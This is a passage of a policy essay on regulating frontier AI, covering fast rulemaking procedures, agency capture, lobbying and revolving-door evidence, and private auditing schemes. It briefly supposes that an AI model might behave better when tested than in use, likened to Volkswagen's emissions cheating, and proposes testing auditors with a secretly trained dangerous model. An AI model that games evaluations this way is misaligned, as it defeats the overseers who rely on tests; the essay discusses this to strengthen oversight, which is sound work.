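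Courts are most willing to let an agency skip public comment when delay would lead to deaths. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld rules, issued without prior comment, that let the government revoke the licences of pilots it considered security threats. In 2022 the Supreme Court let a vaccine requirement for health workers take effect because the government had shown that acting before the winter would prevent infections. But an appeals court rejected a 2012 rule that helped one truck engine maker sell engines that failed an emissions standard, and held that judges should only reluctantly excuse agencies from seeking comment first.

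An agency would have a strong case for skipping public comment if someone suddenly discovered that a model can help build a weapon. Ordinary progress would be a weak reason, because an agency that expects models to improve every few months has time to prepare. Judges are unsympathetic when an agency waits too long and then claims the rule is urgent.

An agency that has good cause can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public comments on it. The agency is then supposed to revise the rule if the comments justify it, but in practice it may not follow through. GAO examined a sample of 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first proposing them. Agencies received comments on 77 of these rules after publication and never responded to the comments on 26 of them. Congress could prevent this by making each interim AI rule expire after six months unless the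 agency had answered the comments.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that some AI rules might also qualify for the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs. The exemption could cover a limit on foreign access to a model, but it would be much harder to apply to a testing requirement for every American developer.

### Guidance and outside standards

An agency can publish guidance even faster, because the APA doesn't require comment on general statements of policy or on an agency's interpretation of existing law. The agency could use guidance to tell developers which new tests it considers adequate. But guidance can't create a legal duty, and courts set it aside when officials enforce it as if it were binding, as a federal appeals court did in 2000 with an EPA document on emissions monitoring. Congress could make AI guidance more useful by providing that a developer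 who follows it has met the statute's testing duty. Developers could still use a different method but would have to prove that it was as good.

Agencies also save themselves a lot of drafting by adopting technical standards that engineering bodies have already written. A rule can refer to such a standard without reprinting it if the Office of the Federal Register approves, and a 1995 law encourages agencies to use standards that private bodies have developed by consensus. The agency must still go through notice and comment, and the rule adopts only the edition it names. If the engineering body publishes a better test the next year, the agency must amend the rule to require it.

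Adopting each new edition of a standard automatically would be faster, but companies would have to obey text that no official had reviewed. The public would have good reason to object, because AI developers employ many of the people qualified to write these standards.

### Rules that set outcomes

An agency has to revise a rule less often if the rule states a result and leaves the method open. For example, it could require developers to show that a model gives a novice no substantial help with biological weapons, rather than require a particular two-week test. That requirement would still make sense after the test had become obsolete.

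The agency could then apply the rule to one model at a time, as the FDA does with drugs. Individual decisions don't need notice and comment, so the agency could ask for a new kind of evidence as soon as it learned that the old kind was unreliable. This is probably the best way to save time on most technical changes.

A rule that requires a particular outcome works only if someone can measure that outcome. For years, Volkswagen cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognized the test and cut pollution while it ran. An AI model might similarly behave better when tested than in use. Case-by-case decisions also make it easier for officials to favor or punish a company, so the agency should publish its reasons and explain any departure from earlier decisions.

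### The proposal to exempt AI licensing

Mark and Scher go further, arguing that an agency licensing AI models couldn't keep up under ordinary procedure and that Congress should therefore exempt it from OIRA review, public comment and the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that act, an agency usually needs the White House budget office's approval before asking ten or more people or companies for information. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

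The case for relief from the paperwork law is fairly strong, although Mark and Scher overstate the time it would save. They put the approval process at up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. When a reporting duty is part of a new rule, many of those steps can run during the rule's own comment period and White House review. An exemption would therefore save little time on the first rule, but more when the agency later changed a questionnaire. The public would lose very little, since the agency would still have to justify the reporting duty.

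OIRA can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one. These reviews sometimes catch conflicts between agencies, but since *Slaughter* the president has had a stronger way to control agencies. Congress could limit each review to two weeks and keep most of the benefit.

Ending public comment would damage legitimacy far more. Companies, scientists and civil-liberties groups would first see a binding rule when it took effect. The agency would also lose information, because commenters may know of a flaw in a test that its staff missed. A court could still strike down the rule as arbitrary, and an agency that hadn't heard the objections would be less prepared to answer them. The comment period usually lasts only 30 to 60 days, though reading and answering the comments takes longer.

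An administration that opposed AI regulation could also use the exemption to repeal a safety test overnight. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception to skip public comment when repealing rules he considered unlawful. If Congress wants a faster procedure for AI, it could let the agency use that procedure only to strengthen or replace a test, and require ordinary notice and comment to weaken one.

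### A timeline for one revised test

Suppose an agency learns that dangerous models can pass its cyberattack test, and it wants to require a better test. The table compares three procedures for making that change. The estimate for the ordinary route uses the maximum times for White House review and assumes four months for each round of drafting. Congress would have to create the short route expressly in the AI statute, because later laws can't override the APA by implication.

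| Step | Ordinary route | Short route with comment | Interim final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence and draft | 120 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| First White House review | 90 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Public comment | 60 days | 21 days | After the rule takes effect |
| Answer comments and redraft | 120 days | 30 days | After the rule takes effect |
| Second White House review | 90 days | 14 days | None before it takes effect |
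| Wait before taking effect | 30 days | None | None |
| Total | 510 days | 109 days | 44 days |
| New models meanwhile, at one every 90 days | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A waiting period for congressional review could add a month or more to any of these totals. The shorter drafting times also depend on the agency already having the evidence. An agency that tests models continually might draft a new requirement in a month, but one that has to hire engineers first would be slow under any procedure.

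The delegation model roughly estimates the loss from delay by multiplying the yearly variance of the technology by the age of the information behind the rule. If the yearly variance is 4, the loss is about 5.6 on the ordinary route, 1.2 on the short route and 0.5 with an interim final rule. Shortening the ordinary procedure therefore reduces the loss by 4.4, while skipping prior comment reduces it by only another 0.7. If comments would improve the rule by more than 0.7, the agency should wait for them.

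The calculation assumes that the danger grows gradually. If a model already in use turns out to help with mass-casualty weapons, 65 extra days could be disastrous, so the interim final rule is the better choice.

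## What agency capture is and how much of it there is

An agency with skilled engineers and a fast procedure could still write rules that suit AI developers. It would then be serving the industry instead of the statute, and the fourth premise of the argument for delegation would fail. It is harder to tell when companies have too much influence over an agency than when a president does. A president can openly give orders and fire people, while companies have to rely on arguments, information and job offers, which are also part of ordinary rulemaking.

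### Three tests for capture

People often call an agency captured whenever it makes a decision that a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. They define capture as a process that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

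1. Describe the public interest precisely enough that others could show the description to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry worked for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to identify. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld. This would work for an AI agency only if its statute were specific and the industry hadn't shaped it.

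A motive isn't enough to prove capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a client advising against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would gradually come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. A benefit to the industry isn't enough either, since almost any rule leaves some companies better off than others.

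If an AI agency replaced a two-week test for biological weapons risk with a two-day test after developers complained, capture would be one of at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | Developers made their case openly, and the agency weighed it against the objections |
| Honest agreement | Scientists with no ties to the industry reach the same conclusion from the same data |
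| Lack of resources | The agency also shortened tests that no developer had complained about |
| Presidential direction | The White House ordered the change for its own reasons |
| Capture | The short test misses dangers named in the statute, and developers got it through pressure, favors or misleading data |

Several of these can be true at once. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at the federal AI testing center to report to it informally. That is presidential direction, but it would also contribute to capture if developers used the White House to soften the center's findings.

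### Weaker rules, higher barriers and matters of degree

Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. Early theorists worried that established companies would use regulation to keep out rivals. An AI licence that cost $50 million might have this effect, because the largest developers could easily afford it and a startup could not. Carpenter and Moss think that most recent allegations concern the opposite problem, which they call corrosive capture, where the industry gets the agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them.

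A federal agency can also weaken regulation by overriding stricter state laws. Carpenter and Moss give the example of two banking regulators that exempted national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. If Congress let an AI agency override state laws, developers would have more to gain from a weak federal rule.

Groups other than companies might also try to capture an AI agency. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He expects a central regulator to face pressure from lawyers, teachers, health care providers and other groups whose incomes AI threatens. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) focuses more on the industry itself, because rapid change,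 a large information gap and a few rich companies make capture more likely.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion a year and prevents $10 billion in expected damage, for a net benefit of $8 billion. If lobbying halves the damage that the rule prevents, the net benefit falls to $3 billion. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If lobbying cuts the prevented damage to $1 billion, the rule has a net cost of $1 billion. This is strong capture, and the public would gain if Congress repealed the rule or replaced it completely.

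Carpenter and Moss's book examines agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation and finds limited capture in each case. Moss and Carpenter conclude that there is no longer compelling evidence for the most extreme diagnoses of capture. As they acknowledge, their strict standard makes capture harder to find, because companies rarely leave a clear record of their intentions.

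### How an industry gains influence

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose a testing rule costs each of five developers $20 million a year and is worth $1 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The rule's benefits are more than three times its costs, but each developer has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while nobody will spend a day defending a $1 benefit. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes the public's failure to organize as a variant of the collective action problem.

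Stigler's theory suggests that the industry will usually get what it wants. Sam Peltzman corrected this in 1976 by pointing out that politicians also lose support when they neglect everyone else. In a simple version of his idea, an official chooses how far to weaken a rule, *w*, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The official gains 10*w* − 5*w*² in support from the industry, so each further concession adds less than the one before. The official also loses 5*kw*² in support because of public anger, where *k* is how closely people are watching. Net support is highest when *w* = 1/(1 + *k*).

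| Public attention (*k*) | How far the official weakens the rule (*w*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |

Stigler's result appears only in the top row, where nobody is watching. AI safety could stay close to that row until a disaster raised *k*, and by then a weak test would already have caused harm.

Companies can also influence officials in less obvious ways. An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it, a risk called the revolving door. An agency that learns about new models mainly from their developers may overlook whatever the developers overlook. Officials who spend their careers among industry engineers can come to share the engineers' outlook without noticing, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this counts as capture only if the industry set out to shape the officials' outlook and the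 public lost as a result.

Companies can also flood an agency with material. Wendy Wagner, who described the science charade, calls this information capture. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, so staff must read thousands of technical pages. Groups with small budgets can't keep up with the argument. Language models have made such pages much easier to write.

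### What business comments achieve

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee, examined whether federal agencies favor companies when writing rules. It compared nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final versions. Only the business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence was greater when companies made up a larger share of the commenters.

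The study shows unequal influence, but it doesn't establish capture. Businesses may have offered better evidence about what the rules would cost, and the study has no separate measure of what would have been best for the public. It also starts with the published proposal, so it misses any influence companies had before then.

That omission may be important. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* summarizes a study by Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules protected submitted only a few general comments. Such lopsided participation makes capture easier, though counting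 meetings can't show whether they changed a rule.

Companies can also lobby the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) while it reviews a rule. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, describes a study of such lobbying by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee in *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*. Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied OIRA, and that the process tended to favor businesses, which usually wanted weaker protections. Lobbyists may concentrate on rules that are likely to change anyway, which would exaggerate their apparent effect.

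*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), however, notes that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence. It also cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the times that agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from wealthy groups while rejecting them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

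Tran and colleagues' own study is the best evidence so far on AI. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is evidence against the idea that companies flood agencies with technical literature, because their comments should then have contained the most citations.

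The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. But citations are a poor measure of some kinds of information. For example, a developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still give the agency information that no university could check. Tran and colleagues also didn't measure whether any comment changed a policy, and their data don't cover private meetings.

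### What the revolving door does

The prospect of an industry job might lead officials to go easy on a future employer or to enforce the rules aggressively to show how much they know, and researchers have found both effects.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them than to other companies. Examiners were also more lenient toward other likely employers, especially in years when those companies were hiring. The extra patents seem to have been lower quality, since later inventors cited them less. The timing makes an innocent explanation less likely, but the study can't show that anyone made a deal.

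Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 accounting fraud cases from 1990 to 2007. Overall, lawyers who later joined private firms that defend such cases had enforced the law more aggressively, though some subgroups showed signs of leniency. The study covers only cases the commission brought, so it would miss investigations dropped as favors.

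The difference may arise because an examiner helps a particular company by approving its application, while a trial lawyer shows skill by winning. An AI agency would have both kinds of job. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw that a developer missed becomes a more attractive hire for every developer, including that one. An official who decides whether to license a model can please a future employer only by approving it. Congress therefore has more reason to restrict the careers of licensing officials than those of testers.

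### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to repeatedly push the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft under a system that lets Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. This creates a conflict of interest similar to that of an auditor paid by the company it audits.

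The House Transportation Committee's final report on the certification, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld important information, including that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

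The report's best evidence of capture concerns the plane's rudder cables, which FAA specialists believed lacked the protection from engine debris that the safety rules required. FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled the specialists. This case comes close to meeting all three of Carpenter and Moss's tests, because the safety rules define the public interest, the managers' decision departed from the specialists' reading of those rules, and Boeing had argued for that decision. The managers might still have honestly believed that the existing design was safe enough.

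MCAS is a less clear case of capture. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The FAA may therefore have been ignorant rather than captured. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Another expert committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, broadly defended the FAA's reliance on manufacturers' employees.

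The record shows in unusual detail how a safety agency can fail because it depends on a company for information. It can't establish how often this happens, because investigators look hardest at the agencies involved in disasters. An AI agency that relied on developers' test results would have the same weakness. Such an agency should at least require developers to report unfavorable results and any later change that makes a reviewed system more powerful.

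### Influence over AI policy

No federal agency yet has general power over frontier models, so researchers can't measure the capture of such an agency and can study only the channels companies might use to achieve it. Kevin Wei and colleagues described these channels in an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others.

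| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status and shared culture | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers reflect which channels experts notice and don't measure which ones work. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and the interviews took place before the industry's largest political campaigns.

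AI companies have increased their lobbying quickly from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). This was 61 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about $4.7 million in the same quarter of 2025. Established technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The Norwegian site Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* relays Financial Times figures for the first half of 2026:

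| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Roughly level |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Roughly level |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

The industry has put much more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The center campaigns for limits on such spending. Its total includes money from both sides of the regulatory debate, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

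Cryptocurrency and AI groups spent $250 million on the midterms and probably got less than their donors hoped. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some of the Democrats' success to anger over data centers. This fits Peltzman's point that an industry loses influence when voters are paying attention. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which a group can create without winning most of its races.

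Several officials have also moved to AI companies. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board in February 2026. In September it hired Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, according to the Chinese news report *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (Eastmoney, 2026). That autumn OpenAI hired a former AI policy official from the national cyber director's office, and then former Army secretary Dan Driscoll, two months after he left the Pentagon (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*).

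These moves don't show that anyone did a company a favor while in office. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, who helped design Trump's AI Action Plan. But Ball had published his case against a central regulator more than a year earlier, so the job can't by itself explain his views. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) found that most of the 27 former federal agency chief AI officers it studied continued the careers they already had. The companies may also be hiring to protect themselves. A security researcher quoted in the Chinese report said that developers had learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's troubles with the administration.

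### Whether Congress is a safer place for the decision

The risk of capture is a reason for Congress to make the rules itself only if companies have less influence over Congress than over an agency. Many critics of delegation conclude from this risk that Congress should make the rules, but Stigler's classic examples of capture, state weight limits for trucks and licensing rules for occupations, were mostly the work of legislatures.

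Boeing also influenced Congress. In October 2018, just over three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, a new law expanded the role of manufacturers' employees in certification. Boeing and its trade associations had lobbied for the change. Congress tightened the system in December 2020, after the crashes drew public attention.

Legislators can also bring industry pressure into an agency. *Policy Influence*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, found that groups lobbying on agency rules did better when more members of Congress supported them, and that members disproportionately supported business-led groups. The link between support and success is a correlation, and legislators may join campaigns that already look likely to succeed. Still, if members of Congress often share an agency's bias toward business, Congress can't be relied on to correct it.

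In the delegation model, suppose the best result for the public is 0, and lobbying shifts Congress's aim by *c* and the agency's by *a*. If Congress writes the statute itself, the public's average loss is *c*² + *s*², where the *s*² arises because Congress can't respond to the shock. If an agency that sees the shock decides, the loss is *a*². With *s* = 3 and a Congress free of industry influence, delegation is better as long as *a* is below 3. If lobbying shifts Congress by 2, the loss under the statute rises from 9 to 13, and delegation is better until *a* reaches about 3.6. If companies influence both equally, delegation is always better.

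Congress has some protection against capture because its votes are public and both chambers must agree before a company gets a favor. Carpenter and Moss also think that deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture, because voters can approve or punish it. But requiring both chambers to agree also makes it easy for an industry that wants no rules to stop a bill. And voters are much more likely to notice a vote to exempt a whole class of models than a change to a laboratory test. The risk of capture is therefore a reason for Congress to decide the broad questions itself, but it gives Congress little reason to write the tests.

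### Remedies inside the agency

An agency could avoid some kinds of capture by refusing to talk to companies, but it would then learn much less about their AI systems. A mathematical model in *Regulatory capture and quality* also implies that making an agency immune to capture isn't generally the best policy. Congress therefore needs remedies that preserve useful contact between agencies and companies.

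Disclosure is cheap and makes other remedies work better. Haeder and Yackee could study lobbying at OIRA only because the office publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders. Their results also show the limits of disclosure, because businesses lobbied successfully even though the public could see whom they met. An AI agency should publish the names of the people at each meeting, the subject, and any documents that companies hand over, with trade secrets removed. Outsiders could then compare what a developer asked for with what the agency did.

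Cooling-off periods measurably affect officials, but not always as intended. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but lets them work for a company it regulates. For many positions, the restriction applies only above a certain salary. Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined federal payroll records in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022) and found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. They estimated that in the agencies most exposed to the revolving door, about a third of regulators gave up roughly 5 percent of their potential pay to stay under the threshold. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

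This suggests that officials value their job prospects outside government and that a salary threshold is easy to avoid. Congress could instead apply the restriction to anyone who decides on licences or penalties, regardless of salary. A long ban on all industry work would risk leaving an AI agency short of engineers, because few would accept a government job that closed off most of their later career options.

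Some evidence suggests that public advocates help. Most states fund an office that represents consumers when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014) that regulators were less generous to the companies where an advocate took part. States that create such offices may already favor consumers, which could explain part of the difference. An AI advocate would also have a harder job, since improvements in a model's safety are more difficult to measure than lower electricity bills. The advocate would need its own engineers and access to confidential test results.

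Competing experts can catch what an agency misses. University researchers in West Virginia, with a small grant from a nonprofit, measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road, and their 2014 results led regulators to the software Volkswagen used to cheat on official tests. They could do this because anyone can rent a car and drive it. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but they would need a legal right of access to examine one before release. Congress could fund several independent teams and require the agency to answer their findings in writing.

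Higher pay is the least proven remedy for capture, although it should help with recruitment. In a randomized experiment in Mexico, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found that higher salaries attracted more able applicants for public jobs, who were no less committed to public service. The experiment didn't test whether better-paid officials resist industry pressure. Even a generous government salary would be far below what leading developers offer, so pay alone won't remove the temptation to join them. But it could make a cooling-off period easier to accept, and Congress could pay licensing officials more in return for a longer wait before they join a developer.

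## Handing the checking to private auditors

A government that can't match the salaries developers pay could have private companies do the testing instead. The government would set a safety goal and license private bodies to check whether developers meet it, and each developer would have to hire one. Recent American proposals call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO).

### Checking a plan and judging a risk

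An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, or judge whether the developer's models are safe enough. Suppose the plan calls for a two-day test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. If the developer ran the test on every model, it passes a compliance audit, even if the test misses most dangers. To judge safety, the auditor would have to work out what the test misses and decide whether the public should accept that risk.

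The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 mainly cover compliance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act draft went further: every six months, an independent verification organization (IVO) would have verified compliance and assessed whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. Unless Congress defined "adequate", a private company would decide for the public which precautions were enough.

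### The case for a market in regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they developed it further, arguing that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry standards leave choices about values to people whom voters can't control. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and private regulators find ways to achieve them.

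One attraction of private regulators is speed. They could change their tests without notice and comment, and might build software that monitors AI systems continuously. Hadfield and Clark think these tools have to improve about as fast as AI does, and that this will take private investment.

Investors could also pay salaries that governments can't, and engineers could leave AI companies to start businesses that check those companies. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would invent good tools even if they could hire the engineers. The UK's AI Security Institute is some evidence against this, since it has built a strong testing team with public money.

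Competing private regulators could try several methods at once. One might inspect training data while another tested samples of a system's output, and the government could compare the results. Hadfield and Clark add that officials would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies. That advantage disappears for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them.

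Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes rewarding developers who follow a licensed private body's standards with a safe harbor, meaning protection from some lawsuits. The private body could revoke the safe harbor if a developer stopped complying.

### The incentive to please the client

A developer that can choose its regulator may well prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each would have to achieve the government's required outcomes to keep its licence.

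This could work for self-driving cars, since officials can count the crashes among each regulator's clients. It is much harder for catastrophic risk, because a careless regulator's clients might go for years without a disaster. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, a panel of experts licenses companies to attack AI models to see whether they will help with biological weapons. A company would qualify if its tests justified "high confidence" that a model gave terrorists no such help. The panel would have to judge the quality of the tests, which takes much of the expertise the government was already short of. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own experts, and that weak or underfunded supervision is a core risk of their plan.

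The number of clients also affects whether a regulator has a financial reason to report honestly. Suppose a regulator has *n* equally profitable clients, and one of them will leave if it gets a bad report. The regulator loses that client if it reports honestly. If it lies, it keeps the client, but with probability *p* the government discovers the lie and revokes its licence, and it loses all *n* clients. Honesty is more profitable only if *p* is greater than 1/*n*, which is 10 percent with ten clients and 50 percent with two. A regulator with a single client risks nothing extra by lying, because an honest report would lose it that client anyway. If three regulators split five frontier developers about evenly, each would have only one or two clients.

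### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor to check their emissions every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing the measurements.

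The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
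- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. It ranged from about $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran repeat checks at some of those plants to see how truthful ordinary audits were.

Many of the auditors' reports were false. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit on soot and dust from their boilers, but repeat checks found 59 percent of plants over it. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without attracting attention. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

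| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than the choice of auditors.

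About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so only the worst polluters risked severe punishment if auditors reported honestly. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

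The experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it can't establish which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might fade after two years if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Congress could charge developers a fee and have an agency pay the auditors from it. Assigning auditors to developers would probably help more, because a developer couldn't replace an auditor for writing an honest report. Even an auditor with only one client could then report honestly without losing its income, although the developer could still tempt it with a bribe or a future job.

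In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but an agency overseeing AI developers may have far fewer to choose from. If only four organizations can test a frontier model for biological risks and two of them recently worked for its developer, the agency is left with two. An auditor might also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to learn a client's business first.

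Repeat checks would be the hardest part. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same technology, so a large, consistent gap between their results pointed to false reporting. But two honest teams could reach different conclusions about an AI model because one was more skilled or had better software. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the repeat check, they would all have reason to use the same methods, and the government would lose the variety that Hadfield and Clark want from competition.

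An agency could test the auditors instead. For example, it could give them a model that researchers had secretly trained to help with a dangerous task, and see which auditors noticed. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes the conditions and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Testing auditors this way would reward them for finding dangers by whatever method worked.

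Honest audits led plants to pollute less only where the regulator was likely to punish them for what the auditors found. If an AI agency rarely acted on bad reports, more truthful auditing would do little for safety.

### The failure of credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave their highest grades to many bundles that later lost much of their value.

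Gujarat's auditors were small firms competing on price, while three large companies dominated credit ratings. A concentrated market should encourage honesty, since a well-known company has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but think recent American history shows that concern for reputation isn't enough without government oversight. They cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

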